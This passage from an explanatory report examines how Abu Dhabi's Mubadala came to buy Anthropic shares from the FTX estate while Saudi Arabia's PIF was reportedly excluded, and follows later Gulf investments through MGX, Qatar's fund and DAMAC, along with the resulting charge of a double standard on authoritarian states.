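The purchase agreement identifies the buyer's owner only by putting "Mubadala" in brackets after the buyer's name. CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024) says Mubadala owns all of the buyer, while Blockworks calls the two companies "associated". The initials in the buyer's name probably come from the Advanced Technology Investment Company, which Abu Dhabi set up in 2008 to invest in computer chips and later folded into Mubadala.

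Abu Dhabi's government owns Mubadala. The fund's chairman in March 2024 was Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). His brother, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, rules Abu Dhabi and is president of the UAE. Professional managers run the fund from day to day, but the ruling family could direct them.

The same is true of the PIF, whose chairman is Saudi Arabia's crown prince and prime minister, Mohammed bin Salman. A fund under the prime minister is perhaps a little closer to the government than one under the ruler's brother, but that difference is a weak reason to accept one and refuse the other.

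### Grounds that applied to both states

American chip rules treated Saudi Arabia and the UAE alike. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended its license requirement for advanced AI chips to dozens of countries beyond China, including both. Officials feared that China would get the chips, or the use of them, through third countries. The rules covered exports, not shareholdings, but if taken as evidence of American suspicion, they would have supported excluding both countries' funds.

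Voting power doesn't separate the two states either, because the shares were the same, with or without votes, whoever bought them.

Both governments had also spied with help from people in American technology or intelligence. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to settle criminal charges over hacking for the UAE's benefit. Neither government needed shares in a company to do this, but a company worried about its secrets would have had reason to distrust both.

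Saudi Arabia's and the UAE's human rights records differ in degree. Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, rated both "not free" in its 2024 report, giving Saudi Arabia 8 points out of 100 and the UAE 18. The UAE had kept the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor in prison since 2017, and in December 2023 it began a mass trial of more than 80 dissidents and activists. United Nations experts reported in January 2024 that accusations of Emirati military support for a Sudanese militia were credible, although the UAE denied them.

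Saudi Arabia had the worse reputation, largely because of the killing of Jamal Khashoggi. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2021 that the crown prince had approved the operation to capture or kill him. Taking the PIF as a shareholder would probably have brought Anthropic more criticism than taking Mubadala did. That could explain the different treatment, but the reason CNBC's source reported was national security.

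### Grounds that separated them

By early 2024, Saudi Arabia and the UAE differed slightly in their ties to Chinese technology, and the difference was recent. CNBC noted that Saudi Arabia was "warming to China", and the Chinese company Huawei had opened a cloud computing center in Riyadh in 2023. But the UAE's ties had worried Washington for longer, and its use of Huawei equipment helped stall its purchase of American F-35 fighter jets in 2021.

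Much of the concern was about G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company in which Mubadala held a stake. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that American officials feared G42 could pass advanced technology to China. The next month G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In February 2024 G42 said it had also sold its Chinese investments.

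G42, the UAE's leading AI company, was moving away from China when Mubadala bought its Anthropic shares, while Saudi Arabia seemed to be moving closer. That difference is real, but G42's break with China was only a few months old, and the main evidence for it was the company's own statements. In January 2024 the chairman of a congressional committee on China was still asking the Commerce Department to consider restrictions on G42. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, often cited as proof that Washington was satisfied, came in April, after the purchase agreement. Mubadala is also separate from G42, and it had opened an office in Beijing in 2023.

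The US government's past treatment of each state's investments is the more persuasive ground for the distinction. Mubadala owned more than 80% of GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker that supplies the US military. In February 2024 the Biden administration announced plans to give GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion in subsidies. If the US government accepted Mubadala as the majority owner of a military supplier, Anthropic had little reason to fear trouble over a 3% stake.

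The most relevant Saudi precedent was instead a forced sale. In November 2023, Bloomberg reported that the US government had forced Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, to sell its shares in Rain AI, a small American company designing AI chips. The order followed a national security review by CFIUS. Anyone at Anthropic who followed the news would have known about it.

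The contrast is incomplete, however. Aramco's fund is distinct from the PIF, which owned shares in Uber and a majority of the American carmaker Lucid. Washington was also not treating Saudi Arabia as an enemy. It had frozen sales of offensive weapons to the kingdom in 2021, but by March 2024 the two governments were negotiating a defense pact. The crown prince met the American secretary of state two days before CNBC published its report.

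Excluding Mubadala would also have left the estate needing other buyers for $500 million of shares, whereas excluding Saudi Arabia may have cost it nothing. Anthropic declined CNBC's request for comment on the sale and has published nothing that fully explains why it treated the two states differently. The history of GlobalFoundries and Rain fits the reported reason best, but nobody has shown that Anthropic's executives had either company in mind.

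### Amodei's 2025 message about Gulf money

In the message that leaked in July 2025, which WIRED published in part, Dario Amodei named the UAE and Qatar, but not Saudi Arabia, as the countries where Anthropic would seek investment.

Amodei's main reason was the cost of competing with rivals, who were already taking Middle Eastern money. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and wrote that without that money Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier of AI.

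The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes Amodei's admission that the investment would "enrich dictators". "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote, according to The American Bazaar. He called enriching dictators "a real downside" but thought a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

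Amodei distinguished between owning shares and controlling the technology. He still opposed building large data centers for training AI in the Gulf, because a government that hosts the chips could use them for military power or to put pressure on democracies. A shareholder with no other role would get only money. But he also saw a risk in the shareholding, since a company that hopes for more money from its investors in later rounds gives them some soft power over it. He proposed taking the investment Anthropic could get without conditions and refusing any conditions that came up later.

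Kurko called the plan an "ethical reversal". If Anthropic had avoided the Gulf when raising its own money until then, the plan reversed that practice, but it did not change whether a Gulf government could be a shareholder, because one had been since the FTX sale. Abu Dhabi's purchase in that sale contradicts Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), which says Anthropic first ruled out "the region's money" and then backtracked.

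### Investments from Qatar and Abu Dhabi

The Qatar Investment Authority was the first Gulf state fund that Anthropic named in its own announcements after the message. On 2 September 2025, six weeks after the leak, Anthropic listed it among the significant investors in a $13 billion round that valued the company at $183 billion. The fund invested again in the $65 billion round of May 2026, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

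Abu Dhabi's later investments came through MGX, a technology investment firm it launched in March 2024, the same month as the FTX purchase. MGX was one of the lead investors in Anthropic's February 2026 round, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). The round raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. Varghese writes in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX already held a stake by then, but doesn't say when or from whom MGX bought it.

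MGX also joined the $65 billion round that Anthropic (2026) announced on 28 May at a valuation of $965 billion. It bought more shares in the November stock market offering. An MGX spokesperson put the firm's unrealized gain at about $20 billion at the close of the first day of trading. The money from the funding rounds went to Anthropic, unlike the money from the FTX purchase.

Anthropic reportedly turned away Saudi money for national security reasons, but it now has MGX as an investor, which makes the distinction between Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi harder to defend on the grounds available in 2024. MGX's founding partners are Mubadala and G42, the company whose Chinese ties had alarmed American officials. Anthropic might reply that G42 had by then shown that its break with China was real and that the US government had accepted it as a partner. But MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed,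 the UAE's national security adviser and another brother of the president.

### DAMAC's purchase from FTX

DAMAC Group, Hussain Sajwani's private Emirati property and investment business, also bought from the FTX estate. In July 2024 it announced that it had invested $50 million in Anthropic as "one of the top investors" buying from FTX (DAMAC Group, 2024). Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic* puts the purchase at about 1.67 million shares, which matches a price of $30 a share.

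DAMAC isn't on the schedule for the first block, and no entry matches its purchase of about 1.67 million shares. Only Mubadala's subsidiary and Jane Street bought more than that, so no single SPV there could have held the whole purchase. DAMAC could have split its money among several SPVs, but it seems more likely that it bought in the second block. Its purchase would have been about 11% of that block, large enough to justify the boast in its announcement.

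Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in 450 million sale* mentions more than a dozen buyers in the second block besides G Squared and Fund FG-BLU. DAMAC may have been one of them or invested through another buyer. According to Sajwani, the group's chief investment officer called at 11:30 one night in 2024 to say they had a couple of hours to bid in a court auction, but his account doesn't settle how DAMAC invested.

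Gulf News reports that Sajwani has added to the holding in every round since, and values it at about $3 billion. *Forbes* puts it at $1.9 billion, with nearly three-quarters in the FTX shares and the rest in a fund run by the venture firm Lightspeed. Gulf News also calls Sajwani the first notable investor from the region to buy into Anthropic, but Mubadala bought ten times as many shares.

### Whether Saudi investors have followed

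No public source identifies a Saudi entity that has invested in Anthropic since 2024, whether directly, through a fund or in the November 2026 offering. Semafor's June 2026 survey of Gulf holdings lists MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority as Anthropic investors. The Saudi company it mentions, the PIF-backed AI firm HUMAIN, had invested in Anthropic's competitor xAI.

Saudi money could still be invested in Anthropic without anyone having reported it. Venture funds seldom publish the names of their own investors, and the PIF has put money into American funds for years. CNBC reported that the PIF was discussing AI investments with the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2024. Since the offering, a Saudi investor could also have bought a small number of listed shares without having to disclose the purchase.

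Anthropic has no known Saudi investor, but that doesn't prove the 2024 exclusion lasted. Saudi Arabia may not have asked to invest, since it has been building up its own AI company and backing xAI, or it may have asked and been refused. Anthropic has now raised money from two Gulf governments and has not publicly said whether it would accept money from a third.

### The charge of a double standard

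In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". Its main concern was China, whose government it said was using AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack other countries. The following month The Intercept accused the company of a "double standard on authoritarianism", because the paper did not mention that Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy, owned part of Anthropic.

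The article exaggerated in suggesting that Anthropic seldom acknowledged this, since the company had named MGX as a lead investor only three months before publication. The more serious criticism is that Anthropic warns about authoritarian governments in general while making one of them richer.

The best reply is that owning a few percent of a company is very different from leading in AI. Mubadala's original stake, about 2.9%, would have been too small to control Anthropic even if the shares had carried votes. A passive shareholder doesn't get the models' underlying code, choose how Anthropic trains them or decide who may use them. The paper warns about which countries build and deploy the most powerful systems. If Gulf money helps an American company stay ahead of Chinese ones, taking it might serve the paper's aim.

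Anthropic applies similar reasoning to its customers. Since September 2025 it has refused to sell Claude to companies that are more than 50% owned by companies from countries such as China. The concern behind that rule is ownership that brings control, and the Gulf funds own far less than half of Anthropic.

But the reply barely addresses the money. If Mubadala kept all the shares it bought for $500 million, they were worth about $16.2 billion at the close of the first trading day. A government can spend such a gain on surveillance or weapons as easily as on schools. Amodei concedes this point in his phrase about enriching dictators.

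Its account of influence is also too narrow. MGX has invested in Anthropic repeatedly, and a company that expects to need more capital has a reason to keep such an investor happy. This is the soft power that Amodei worried about in 2025. There is no public evidence that MGX has used this power, though outsiders would be unlikely to know if it had.

In Abu Dhabi's case, too, it is hard to separate holding shares from leading in AI, because Abu Dhabi plainly wants to be an AI power in its own right and its shareholdings are part of that plan. MGX owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and it is buying and building data centers.

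The reply also doesn't explain why Anthropic would treat the two governments differently in the FTX sale. If a small, passive stake is harmless in Abu Dhabi's hands, it should have been about as harmless in Saudi Arabia's. Anthropic can defend taking Mubadala's money by arguing that such shareholders have little power, or refusing Saudi money by arguing that even a small stake is a security risk. To defend both, it needs a reason to trust one government more than the other.
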